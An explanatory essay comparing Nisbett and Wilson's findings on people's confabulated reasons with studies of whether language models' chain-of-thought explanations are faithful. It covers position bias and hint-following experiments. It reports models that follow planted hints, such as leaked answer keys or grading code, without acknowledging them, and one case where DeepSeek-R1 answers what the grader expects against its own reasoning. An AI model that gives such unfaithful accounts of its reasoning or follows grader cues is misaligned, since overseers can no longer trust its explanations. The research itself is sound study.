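# How well people know the causes of their judgments, and what that means for judging language models' explanations

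## Stated reasons and actual causes in people and in language models

People give reasons for their choices, and so do language models, the AI systems that produce the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Psychologists have studied for decades how well people's reasons match the actual causes of their choices. More recently, AI researchers have run similar experiments on models' explanations, and some cite the human studies when interpreting their results.

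*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and picked the one they thought best. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in a language model, Qwen3-8B, which was asked to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model's written reasoning attributed its choice of *Phineas and Ferb* to the show having been a big hit. But the model picked the show in 30 of 30 attempts when it was at the top of the list and in 4 of 30 when it was at the bottom. Fame may have played some part, but the reasoning is a poor guide to the choice, because anyone who relied on it would expect the model to pick a famous show wherever it appeared in the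 list.

### Content, answer and process

People can report on the content of their thinking (what they were attending to, remembering or feeling), on the answer they reached, or on the process, meaning what caused the answer and how. Nisbett and Wilson illustrate the difference with an acquaintance who had just recalled his mother's maiden name and tried to explain how he did it. He told them he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which happened to be the name he wanted. He may well have been right that he thought of his uncle first, but the uncle's name is an intermediate result, which is content, and he didn't explain how his memory produced it.

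Nisbett and Wilson doubt how well people know the mental processes behind their judgments. They accept that people know what they are attending to and what they currently sense, and that people know their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than an observer does. They argue that people trust their own accounts of causes partly because it is easy to mistake this knowledge of mental content for knowledge of process.

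Mistakes about the causes of a choice are not always separate from mistakes about the content of one's thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Introspection* (2010) reports an objection along these lines from the philosopher Peter Carruthers. Suppose a shopper explains a choice of stockings by saying "I thought this pair was softest", but made that up afterwards. The shopper is then wrong about what caused the choice and also about what they thought, since they never had that thought.

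The same distinction applies to models. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a study that traced how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of components worked like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size, while others did calculation. The model's answer was correct, but when asked how it got the result, it described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying, which it had not used. Models also produce statements such as "I'm uncertain", which purport to describe an internal state without giving any steps. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) treats these as a separate kind of self-explanation that needs its own tests, so results about written reasoning do not automatically apply to them.

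### Nisbett and Wilson's three claims

Nisbett and Wilson drew on a review of earlier experiments and a series of small studies of their own. They argued for three conclusions:

1. People often cannot report accurately how a particular stimulus affected a judgment, a choice or another response that involves inference. Sometimes they do not notice the stimulus, or do not notice that their own response has changed.
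2. When people report such an effect, they may not be consulting any memory of the process. They may instead be judging how plausible the stimulus is as a cause.
3. People's reports are sometimes correct, but only because the theory they applied happened to fit the case.

Experiments can support the first claim directly. The other two are an account of where reports come from, and they rely on causal theories, which are shared beliefs about what usually causes what. A person may apply such a theory to their own case instead of introspecting. Nisbett and Wilson give the example of a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. On their account, he asked himself why people enjoy parties in general, found an obvious answer, and used private information only to check quickly that none of his worst enemies had been there.

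People get their causal theories from several sources. Some theories are explicit rules, such as stopping when a traffic light is changing. Culture also passes on looser assumptions, for instance that flowers put people in a good mood. People notice some patterns themselves, and when they have no other evidence, they may link a cause and an effect because the two seem alike. Nisbett and Wilson do not think most of these theories are false. People go wrong when they apply a reasonable theory to a case it does not fit.

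They conclude from this that people should identify a cause correctly when it is salient and plausible and few other plausible causes could mislead them. Someone who has just been hit by a stranger will say that he dislikes the stranger and correctly explain why. People should go wrong when the cause is hard to notice or seems too trivial to matter, such as the order in which they saw a set of objects. Insomniacs, for example, tended to blame stress or chronic anxiety for their bad nights and to overlook an overheated room or irregular hours.

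The main evidence for this account is that the errors follow a pattern. Nisbett and Wilson gave some people only a description of an experiment and asked them what would influence a participant. They made much the same mistakes as the people who had taken part, as one would expect if both groups were using the same causal theories.

Nisbett and Wilson state several limits of their studies. They picked many of the test situations because they expected people to be wrong in them, so the results do not estimate how often people are wrong in daily life. Their own guesses about which stimuli would matter were no more accurate than the participants' reports. They also concede that they have not shown that people could never be accurate. Testing that would require interrupting a process while it was under way and coaching people to attend to it. They claim only that ordinary introspection does not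 yield accurate answers to questions asked seconds or minutes later.

### Confabulation and privileged access

Confabulation means sincerely giving a false account of why one did something. The standard example comes from patients whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga showed a chicken claw to the half of a patient's brain that controls speech and a snow scene to the other half. The patient's right hand then pointed to a picture of a chicken and his left hand to a snow shovel. Asked why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The half that controls speech had not seen the snow scene, so his explanation connected only what it had seen, which was the claw and the two choices.

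That case is unusually clear because the experimenter knew which half of the brain had received which picture. False reports are harder to tell from true ones in healthy people, and two terms help. Introspective access is knowledge of one's own mental processes that does not come from observing one's behaviour or from general theories about people. Privileged access is self-knowledge that is more accurate than what an informed outside observer could infer.

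Nisbett and Wilson argue that a correct report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has only a general description of the situation. They cite a study in which people read a job applicant's file and judged her. The readers were very accurate about what had affected their estimate of her intelligence, but so were outsiders who had never seen the file. The readers' reports of what had made them like her bore almost no relation to the true effects, and the outsiders' guesses were no better.

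Requiring people to identify the causes of their judgments better than an observer can is a demanding standard. When a cause is obvious to everybody, a person who knows it from the inside can only tie with the observer, so a tie neither proves nor rules out introspective access. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the evidence for treating self-knowledge and knowledge of others alike remains contentious. It also reports that most psychologists and philosophers now accept a moderate version of the conclusion, that people's advantage in knowing the causes of their own judgments is smaller than non-psychologists tend to assume. The entry adds that some would not count knowledge of causes as introspection, in which case these failures tell us little about how well people know their own pains or beliefs.

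### Chain of thought, faithfulness and the cue test

A chain of thought is the reasoning text a language model writes before its answer. Developers encourage it mainly because models often solve more problems correctly when they work in steps. The text also looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, and many people read it that way.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the answer. Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combined to guide the decision. It does not have to list every internal computation. In their example, a model must find the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm. It works out that the third side is 13 cm and the perimeter 30 cm. Suppose the prompt also contains a false hint that the three sides add up to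 32 cm. The model may write out the same steps, put 32 in the last line and never mention the hint, so that a reader could not tell why the answer had changed.

Faithfulness is different from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to its readers. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, take this contrast from the computer scientists Jacovi and Goldberg and stress that an explanation can have either quality without the other. Reading an explanation closely may show that it is implausible, but researchers need information about the cause from outside the explanation to find out whether it is faithful.

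A cue test supplies that information. A cue is any feature of a situation or prompt that can shift an answer, for example a hint, an anchor or the order of the options. The researchers put the same question to a model with and without the cue and see whether the answer changes. If it does, they look at whether the explanation says that the cue mattered. The result is an acknowledgement rate:

acknowledgement rate = (changed answers whose explanation says the cue mattered) ÷ (all answers the cue changed)

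Turpin, Michael and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they reordered the options in a multiple-choice prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues' summary, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option that the ordering favoured, and when it was wrong they still wrote detailed arguments for it without mentioning the ordering. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. Later work has extended the test to reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length before answering. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises the findings since then as showing that reasoning models are more faithful than other models, but far from perfect.

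In a cue test, a model may answer the same question differently on two tries, so one changed answer is weak evidence that the cue had an effect. Karvonen and colleagues therefore sample 30 responses to each version of a prompt, and count an edit as having changed the model's behaviour only if it shifts the rate of that behaviour by at least 50 percentage points. Repeated sampling is harder with people, who can't answer a question a second time as if they had never seen it. Psychologists usually compare a group that saw the cue with one that did not, which shows that the cue had an effect but not which individuals it affected. Smith and Miller made this objection to Nisbett and Wilson in 1978, arguing that group averages cannot establish what access any one person had to the causes of their judgment.

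Researchers also have to decide what counts as an acknowledgement. *Lie to Me* (2026) used two automatic methods to classify explanations, which gave overall faithfulness rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. The choice of method alone makes rates from different studies hard to compare.

Even a reliable rate measures only part of faithfulness. Barez and colleagues point out that an explanation may mention the hint but omit other important causes, or include steps that didn't affect the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue, conversely, that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A planted hint is also a rather artificial cause. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looks instead for "unverbalized biases", factors that systematically sway a model's decisions on tasks such as loan approval but never appear in its reasoning as a justification.

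### Three uses of the comparison with people

Papers about AI by Barez and colleagues and by Šekrst and Geld cite Nisbett and Wilson. Writers may compare models with people for quite different purposes, and the comparison needs more support for some purposes than for others.

Taken alone, the fact that people confabulate is a reason to be careful with their explanations, but it doesn't make a model's explanations more reliable. It can still be used to excuse models, since it may seem unfair to demand faithful explanations from a machine when people rationalise too. Barez and colleagues raise and reject this argument, partly because other evidence is often available to check what people say.

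The comparison can also be used to explain why models behave as they do. Barez and colleagues note that brains and language models both do many things in parallel and then produce a single orderly story. They call parts of this analogy speculative and warn against treating models as if they thought like humans. The same caution seems to apply to Nisbett and Wilson's account. Models learn from human writing, which is full of stock explanations, so a model could give the same plausible reasons as a person without arriving at them the same way. The addition example fits this reading, since people usually describe doing sums as carrying digits.

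Borrowing experimental controls requires much less similarity between people and models. Šekrst and Geld make this point about experiments in which researchers secretly swap the item a person chose. Those experiments can expose a false report because the researchers have a record of the original choice that does not depend on what the person says later. A model's explanation needs an equally independent check.

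Nisbett and Wilson proposed another control for studies of experts such as stockbrokers, who may know from their training how much weight each factor should get. They would ask the brokers about their weights before the task, or about the weights an average colleague uses, and credit the brokers' later reports only for accuracy beyond those answers. Karvonen and colleagues applied similar logic to language models. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would alter behaviour, using data about each model's own behaviour and data about the other's. A model with privileged access should have predicted its own behaviour better than the other model could after training on the same data, but the two did equally well.

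## The stockings experiment and position effects

Nisbett and Wilson ran two studies in shops that they presented as a consumer survey. In one, 378 passers-by compared four different nightgowns, and in the other, 52 people compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The interviewer asked each person which item was the best quality and then why they had picked it.

Nisbett and Wilson found the position effect by accident. They had tried to vary how the garments smelled, which did not work, but in both studies people favoured the items towards the right. They chose the far-right pair of stockings over the far-left pair by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, nearly everyone said no, usually with a worried glance that suggested they thought they had misunderstood the question or that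 the interviewer was mad.

### How many shoppers did position affect?

Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, cite figures from a fuller account of the experiment that Wilson and Nisbett published in 1978. Of the 52 shoppers, 12% chose the leftmost pair of stockings, 17% the second, 31% the third and 40% the rightmost, which fits counts of 6, 9, 16 and 21.

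Such a lopsided result does not mean that position swayed everyone. Suppose that without any position effect the shoppers would have spread themselves evenly over the four identical pairs, with 25% choosing each. The smallest share of shoppers whose choice position must have changed is then the total surplus above 25%:

smallest share changed = (31 − 25) + (40 − 25) = 21%

Eleven of the 52 shoppers switching from a pair on the left to a pair on the right would be enough to produce the result. The other 41 could have truthfully told the interviewer that position made no difference to them.

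The true number may be much higher than 11, because shoppers whom position pushed in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. The minimum of 11 is also rough because so few people took part. With no position effect, chance alone would typically produce a surplus of about five shoppers out of 52.

Nearly everyone denied the effect, so some of the denials were almost certainly false. But up to four in five could have been true, and the data don't show which ones. This illustrates Smith and Miller's complaint that group averages cannot establish what any one person knew.

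The same calculation gives a much smaller figure for ordinary shopping. Nakajima and his co-authors counted the gaps on shelves in three Japanese supermarkets. Where the same product filled four adjacent rows, shoppers had taken 127, 143, 165 and 181 items, from left to right. An even split would be 154 per row, so position could have produced this pattern by changing as few as 38 of the 616 choices, or about 6%. The difference between the two end rows was still statistically significant.

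### Could the shoppers' answers have been right?

Nisbett and Wilson raise two objections to their own studies. One is that a cue such as position may have been necessary for a choice without being sufficient. A shopper might choose a nightgown because she liked its cut, but have passed over it if it had been on the far left. Her choice would depend on both the cut and the position, so explaining it by the cut alone would be correct but incomplete.

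This objection is a good defence of the people who judged nightgowns, which really did differ, but a weaker one of the people who judged stockings. A fine knit might explain why someone liked the pair they chose, but not why they preferred it to three other pairs with the same knit. The objection also doesn't excuse saying that position had no effect, which is false even if position was only one of several things the choice depended on.

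The other objection is that people may have denied the effect to avoid looking silly. Their worried glances fit this explanation and real bafflement equally well. Newell and Shanks's 2014 critical review, *Unconscious influences on decision making*, sets out standards for testing whether someone is aware of an influence. One is that the answer should not depend on factors irrelevant to the behaviour, such as the wish to make a good impression. An odd question asked face to face by a stranger does not meet that standard very well.

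Nisbett and Wilson argue against embarrassment as the explanation for the denials by saying that people who knew about position effects would try to overcome them, and the effects would then disappear. That seems plausible when giving in to the effect could lead to a worse choice, as it might for an employer reading job applications in order. But a shopper who noticed herself favouring the right-hand stockings had no such reason to resist, because all four pairs were the same and the interviewer wanted her to name one. So embarrassment may explain some of the denials.

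### Position and the order of looking

Newell and Shanks think position was the wrong thing to ask about. They distinguish the information that triggers a decision from the earlier causes that supplied that information. Someone may order spinach because she believes it is healthy, and believe that because of something her mother told her years ago. Even if she has forgotten the conversation, she can still correctly give her reason for ordering spinach.

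Newell and Shanks apply this to the stockings. People usually inspect a row of objects from left to right, and Wilson and Nisbett confirmed in 1978 that their shoppers had done so. Suppose each shopper also followed a rule of preferring the current pair if it was no worse than the one before. With four identical pairs, she would choose the one on the far right. Position would matter only because it set the order of inspection, and her decision would rest on comparing quality, just as she said. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be strange to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that choice. They credit the basic argument to Smith and Miller.

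Taken literally, the rule predicts that every shopper would choose the pair on the far right, but only 40% did. A looser version of the rule comes closer to that figure. It assumes that shoppers compare each new pair with their favourite so far and, finding no real difference, pick one of the two as if at random. The last pair has to win only one comparison, so it ends up as the favourite half the time. The third pair has to win two, and the first and second pairs each have to win three.

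| | Far left | Second | Third | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoppers' actual choices | 12% | 17% | 31% | 40% |
| A coin toss at each comparison | 12.5% | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |

With 52 shoppers, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The match shows that inspecting items in order can lead people to strongly favor those on the right in their choices, even if they have no liking for the right or for whatever they saw last. It does not show what the shoppers did, since other rules might fit equally well.

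This makes it quite possible that the shoppers knew how they had decided. Newell and Shanks point out that a real test would have asked whether the shoppers had compared the pairs one after another, and Nisbett and Wilson did not ask that. But the shoppers were still wrong that the pair they chose was better than the rest. Their answers would also have misled anyone trying to predict what they would choose from a rearranged table. And when the interviewer asked whether position could have affected their choice, the correct answer for at least some of them was yes, because it had an effect through the order in which they looked at the pairs.

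Later research suggests that the rightward preference depends heavily on the setting. Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues (2006) say in *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation* that the preference appears only in a specific spatial arrangement. Nakajima and colleagues describe an experiment with athletic socks that reproduced it only when passers-by were short of time. They also cite a study of southern California supermarkets in which shoppers avoided the ends of the shelf and took 71% of items from the middle two of four rows.

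Position might also affect choices through ease of reach, not only through order of inspection. In an earlier experiment by Nakajima, participants picked household goods from shelves in a mock shop while wearing a blood-pressure cuff on one arm, which led them to reach with the other. Those who used their right hand took 62% of their items from the far right, and those who used their left took 63% from the far left. Participants might well have known that they were taking whatever was easiest to reach, but a question about "position" could still have puzzled them.

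Kuehberger and colleagues also found that people can correctly predict the rightward preference if they have enough detail to imagine the situation. This counts against the idea that position never occurs to anyone as a possible cause. If people rely on shared theories about causes, as Nisbett and Wilson believe, those theories may be easier to improve than the original denials suggest, although predicting an effect is different from noticing it in one's own choice.

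### What introspection should be expected to detect

*Telling Just What We Know* (*Philosophy*, 2025) defends introspection against the sceptical conclusions that others have drawn from the stockings experiment. It argues that sceptics mistake what introspection is supposed to reveal, which is the process of deciding and not the psychological causes of that process. It also argues that they confuse introspection with other activities, such as reasoning about a decision or looking back on it.

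If that is right, a shopper who is aware of comparing the fabrics has introspected successfully, even if she doesn't know that position affected the result. The second complaint also has some merit, because Nisbett and Wilson questioned people only after they had chosen.

However, the argument protects introspection by narrowing what it is expected to do. "Why did you choose that pair?" is normally a question about causes. If introspection can't be expected to find causes, people who confidently answer such questions must be getting at least part of the answer from somewhere else, as Nisbett and Wilson would agree. The article therefore credits people with more self-knowledge than Nisbett and Wilson did, but gives little more reason to rely on people's explanations of their choices.

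### Position effects in language models

The nearest equivalent to the stockings experiment comes from *A Cue's Hidden Price* by Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026). They showed language models two products with the same ratings and specifications and asked which one they would recommend to a customer. The models, mostly older ones such as GPT-4o, had to answer with a single word, "Left" or "Right". When the prices were equal and neither product had an added selling point, every model chose the first product almost every time, whereas the shoppers had favoured the last.

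A small price increase was enough to overcome this preference in most of the models. Buecheler and colleagues raised the price of the first product until the model switched to another. Models that were highly sensitive to price switched after an increase of at most 3.2%. GPT-4o mini switched at 14%, and two small models that were largely insensitive to price needed an increase of more than 80%. In the price-sensitive models, position seems to have served mainly as a tie-breaker, as it may have for people choosing between identical stockings.

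Position can matter much more when the options differ. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had models shop on a mock website with eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions and varied prices, ratings and reviews at random to estimate the effect of each. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price. All three models tested preferred the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column and Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top.

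In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), people and models chose songs from randomly ordered lists, and the people favoured songs listed early far more strongly than most of the models did.

### Models as judges

Much of the research on position bias in language models is about their use as judges. Developers often show a model two answers to the same question and ask which is better, because this is cheaper than asking people. To check for position bias, researchers present each pair in both orders. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) did this with 1,200 pairs and four models that had to pick a winner. Reversing the order changed the verdict on 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

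Some of those changes may not be caused by position. Suppose a judge prefers one answer but picks it only with probability *p* each time, because its output varies from run to run. It will then contradict itself on two runs with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 50%. A judge that picked its preferred answer 86% of the time would change its verdict on 24% of pairs even if order had no effect. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) uses this 50% ceiling to interpret its results. Its Llama and Qwen judges had reversal rates below the ceiling, so their reversals could be ordinary noise or mild position bias. A Gemma judge showed clearer position bias, choosing whichever answer came first an estimated 88% of the time.

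Overall totals can also hide how often order matters. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tested how models decide legal disputes after reading arguments from both sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reasoned before answering, found for the party it read about first in 43.5% of trials, not significantly different from half. Yet reversing the order changed the winner in 18% of trials. Random variation probably explains little of this, since the model gave its more common verdict 97% of the time without any arguments to read. Depending on the model, reversing the order changed between 11% and 58% of verdicts. Position may likewise have affected more stocking choices than the totals show, so 21% is only a minimum.

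Order seems to matter most when a judge has trouble telling the answers apart. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges agreed with reference verdicts on 60–69% of the pairs where order made no difference, but on only 47–51% of the pairs where it did, which is about as often as guessing would. Simple classifiers trained on the judges' internal activity could also predict, from a single ordering, whether the verdict would change if the answers were swapped. The judges' internal activity therefore contains information about their sensitivity to order, though they may not be able to put all of it into words.

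### Do the explanations mention order?

Choices alone cannot provide an acknowledgement rate. Buecheler and colleagues collected single-word recommendations without reasons, and the proportion of verdicts that a judge reverses does not show how the judge justified them.

The clearest examples are still Qwen3-8B's choice of a television show and the reordered multiple-choice prompts that Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave to GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In both cases, order influenced the models' answers, but the models gave other reasons for them. Qwen3-8B is small and the other two models are old, so these examples are weak evidence of how often the best current models mention order.

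Asking for reasons does not seem to prevent position bias. Allouah and colleagues told their shopping models to explain, before buying, which criteria they had used, how each product measured up and why the chosen one was better. Position still had large effects. A model could in principle reveal such an effect without naming it, for instance by writing that it would keep the first product unless a later one was clearly better. Newell and Shanks's objection would then apply to the model too, since its text would correctly describe the rule by which position affected its choice.

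Allouah and colleagues also told the models to ignore position, but this did little to reduce the effect. Being told to ignore something is not the same as knowing that it has influenced you. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that Nisbett and Wilson's assumption that position effects would disappear if people knew about them extends to models.

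## Cues that change answers but go unmentioned

Many cue tests on language models use hints, which point to one answer. Two human experiments resemble these tests more than the stockings study does, because their cues also pointed to particular answers. Nisbett and Wilson ran one and describe the other, which the psychologist Norman Maier published in 1931.

### Word pairs and the awareness ratio

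Nisbett and Wilson had 81 male psychology students memorise a list of word pairs. Eight of the pairs were each meant to cue a target word in a later task. For example, they expected students who had learned "ocean-moon" to be more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. All eight cues raised the share of students who gave the target word, on average from 10% to 20%.

Right after the task, Nisbett and Wilson asked the students why they had given each answer. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the word pairs, but they almost never mentioned a pair as a reason. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, their mother used it, or they liked the box. When Nisbett and Wilson asked specifically about the pairs, about a third of the students said the words had probably affected their answers.

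That third might seem to have been at least partly aware of the influence. To check, Nisbett and Wilson compared the number of students who reported an influence with the number the cue had probably influenced. They called the result an awareness ratio and calculated it for each target word:

awareness ratio = (people who report that the cue influenced them) ÷ (estimated number of people it influenced)

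The estimate is the number of people who gave the target word with the cue minus the number who gave it without the cue. Suppose 40 students learn the pair "ocean-moon" and 40 do not, and 8 in the first group and 4 in the second answer "Tide". The pair then influenced an estimated 4 students. If 3 students say it influenced them, the awareness ratio is 3 ÷ 4, or 75%. If 6 say so, the ratio is 150%, and at least 2 of them are probably wrong.

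If people could tell when a pair had influenced them, the ratio should be near 100% for every word. The ratios ranged from 0 to 244%. For some words, nobody reported an influence even though the pair had changed some answers, and for others, many more students reported an influence than the pair had probably affected. This makes sense if the students were judging how plausible each pair sounded as a cause, since some pairs would sound more plausible than others regardless of their real effect. Even a ratio of 100% would not prove awareness, because the 4 students who reported an influence might not be the 4 whose answers the pair had changed.

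The spread is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because each ratio depends on a handful of students. In the invented example, chance would typically move the estimate of 4 up or down by about 3, so with 3 students reporting an influence, the ratio could easily be 43% (3/7) or 300% (3/1). The estimate is also a minimum, because it excludes students who would have thought of Tide anyway. The pair might still have helped bring Tide to mind for such a student, who would then have good reason to report an influence.

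The students' first, unprompted answers don't depend on this calculation. If the rate of target answers doubled, about half of the cued students who answered "Tide" would have done so without the cue, and "my mother uses Tide" may have been a good explanation for them. For the other half, it left out the cue that had changed their answer. Hardly anyone in either half mentioned the pairs, although they remembered them.

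### The two-cord puzzle

Maier hung two cords from the ceiling of a room full of objects such as poles, clamps and extension cords, and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. People easily found some solutions, such as lengthening a cord with an extension cord. After each one, Maier told them to find another. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord, set it swinging, and catch it while holding the other.

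Most people could not think of this on their own. After they had been stuck for several minutes, Maier, who had been wandering around the room, casually set one of the cords in motion. People then typically found the solution within 45 seconds. But when Maier asked how the idea had come to them, they gave answers such as "It just dawned on me." One, a psychology professor, described imagining monkeys swinging from trees. Slightly under a third said that the moving cord had helped, and only after persistent questioning.

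Maier also showed some people a decoy, a weight twirling on a cord, before the helpful cue of the moving cord. He had already found that the twirling weight did not help people solve the problem, but all of them said that it had helped and that the moving cord had played no part. Nisbett and Wilson take this as a reason to doubt even the people who correctly named the moving cord. Those people may have picked the most plausible cause they had seen, which happened to be the right one because there was no decoy.

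The twirling weight may have been useless on its own but useful together with the moving cord, for instance because it made people think of using a weight. People who credited it would then have been partly right, though still wrong to dismiss the moving cord. Nisbett and Wilson also point out that Maier used only one type of problem, and that people may find spatial reasoning especially hard to put into words. The decoy is still a valuable control because it can reveal when people name the right cause for the wrong reason, which counting correct reports cannot do.

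### How often models mention the hints they follow

Much of the recent work on models starts from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025). They gave two reasoning models multiple-choice questions with six types of hint. According to *Lie to Me*, when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

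*Lie to Me* extended the test to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each of six types of hint, which always pointed to a wrong answer. Five of the types were pieces of text, and after seeing these, models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 then read the models' reasoning and judged whether it relied on the hint. The share judged to do so, called the acknowledgement rate, ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often.

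These rates are much higher than those Chen and colleagues found. DeepSeek-R1, which both studies tested, had a rate of 74.8% in *Lie to Me*, almost twice its earlier figure. The studies judged answers differently, and the hints in *Lie to Me* were more explicit, which may have made models more likely to mention them. Each model answered each version of a question only once, so some switches may have happened by chance, with no influence to acknowledge.

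The rates also depend on which part of the output you read. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought and then a shorter final answer for the user. A keyword search in *Lie to Me* found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025), in *Unspoken Hints*, used maths and logic problems without answer options, and some of their hints were correct. Their results make it possible to calculate something like an awareness ratio for a model. GPT-4o solved 17.5% of a set of competition maths problems unaided. When the prompt included a line of "restricted data" that gave the answer, it got 70.8% right, but it mentioned the line in only 3.1% of its responses:

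awareness ratio = 3.1 ÷ (70.8 − 17.5) ≈ 6%

When the prompt attributed the answer to a professor instead, GPT-4o got 47.9% right and mentioned the hint 4.2% of the time, for a ratio of about 14%. Nobody asked GPT-4o about the hints, so the fair comparison is with the students' unprompted explanations, which almost never mentioned the word pairs.

Whether a model mentions a hint can depend on the hint's form. On the same problems, Gemini 2 Flash never mentioned the professor's answer when it was given as a plain, correct number. When the hint was a short calculation that led to the correct number, the model mentioned it in 78% of its responses. The model may have needed to write out the calculation to use the hint, whereas it could copy a plain number without comment.

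GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash are old models. In August 2026, a repeat of Chen and colleagues' test covered 30 models, including ten Claude models, ten GPT models and four Gemini models. All 30 followed some wrong hints, although the newer Claude models did so less often than the older ones. Anthropic had reported that its newer models used such hints much less, and in some settings hardly at all. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them.

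Researchers could see only a summary of the reasoning for the newest Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models in that test. A summary may leave out a hint that the full reasoning mentions, so a low rate of mentioning hints could partly reflect how the summary was made. Comparing these models with older ones whose full reasoning researchers could read is therefore risky.

All 30 models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap arose because models sometimes found the correct answer without the hint's help. Leaving out questions that a model could sometimes answer correctly without a hint reduced the gap to 19 points. The rest may arise because a wrong hint is more likely to conflict with the model's own working, which its reasoning then has to address. *Lie to Me* used only wrong hints, so its acknowledgment rates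 may be too high for hints in general.

### Mentioning a hint and crediting it

The students who had learned "ocean-moon" could remember the pair without realising that it had affected their answer. Similarly, a model's reasoning can mention a hint without treating it as a reason for the answer. The best evidence of this comes from *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), which used the same 10,276 changed answers as *Lie to Me*. One of its methods searched the reasoning for phrases that referred to the hint, such as "the professor suggested". In another, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint.

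| What the hint told the model | Phrase search found a mention | Claude Sonnet 4 found reliance |
|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 96.8% | 53.9% |
| Someone got this answer from the answer key without authorisation | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 79.8% | 77.7% |
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 67.9% | 35.5% |
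| Tags attached to the question list this as the answer | 59.8% | 69.9% |

Models almost always mentioned the professor, but according to Claude Sonnet 4 they relied on the professor's opinion in only about half the cases. For example, a model might note in its reasoning what the professor believes, say that it will check, and then argue for the same wrong answer. A reader would know about the hint but might conclude that the model had reached its answer independently. The search missed some mentions, which is probably why the last row shows more reliance than mentions.

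This difference can change which models look most faithful. Young also combined the phrase search with a panel of three other models, which judged the cases the search had missed. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by this combined method, with an acknowledgement rate of 98.9%, but seventh by Claude Sonnet 4's judgment, with 68.3%.

Judging whether a model's reasoning relied on a hint is difficult, as one of DeepSeek-R1's answers in the August 2026 test shows. The question was about a competent 87-year-old woman who refuses insulin, and the prompt included, as a hint, grading code that accepted only option B, seeking a court-appointed guardian. The reasoning repeatedly returned to the code but kept favouring option C, respecting her refusal, and ended by choosing it. Yet the final answer was B, with several arguments for appointing a guardian and no mention of the code. Claude Opus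 4.8 judged that the reasoning had relied on the hint, while the older Claude 3 Opus judged that it had not. Across DeepSeek-R1's answers, Claude 3 Opus's judgments gave a much lower acknowledgement rate than Claude Opus 4.8's. The lower rate was close to the one Chen and colleagues had published.

A model that follows a hint without mentioning it can still reach its answer through the reasoning it writes. *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that a hint may influence many small choices as the model writes, such as which consideration to raise next. This would bias the argument from the start. The text may omit the hint because mentioning it would not help the model reach an answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* goes further and argues that reasoning that omits the hint can still be faithful. Similarly, a student may have thought of Tide because of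 the word pair, then remembered that their mother used it and chosen it partly for that reason.

### Answers to follow-up questions

Nisbett and Wilson first asked the students an open question about why they had given each answer, then asked about the word pairs. Studies of models have used both kinds of question, and the results are not interchangeable.

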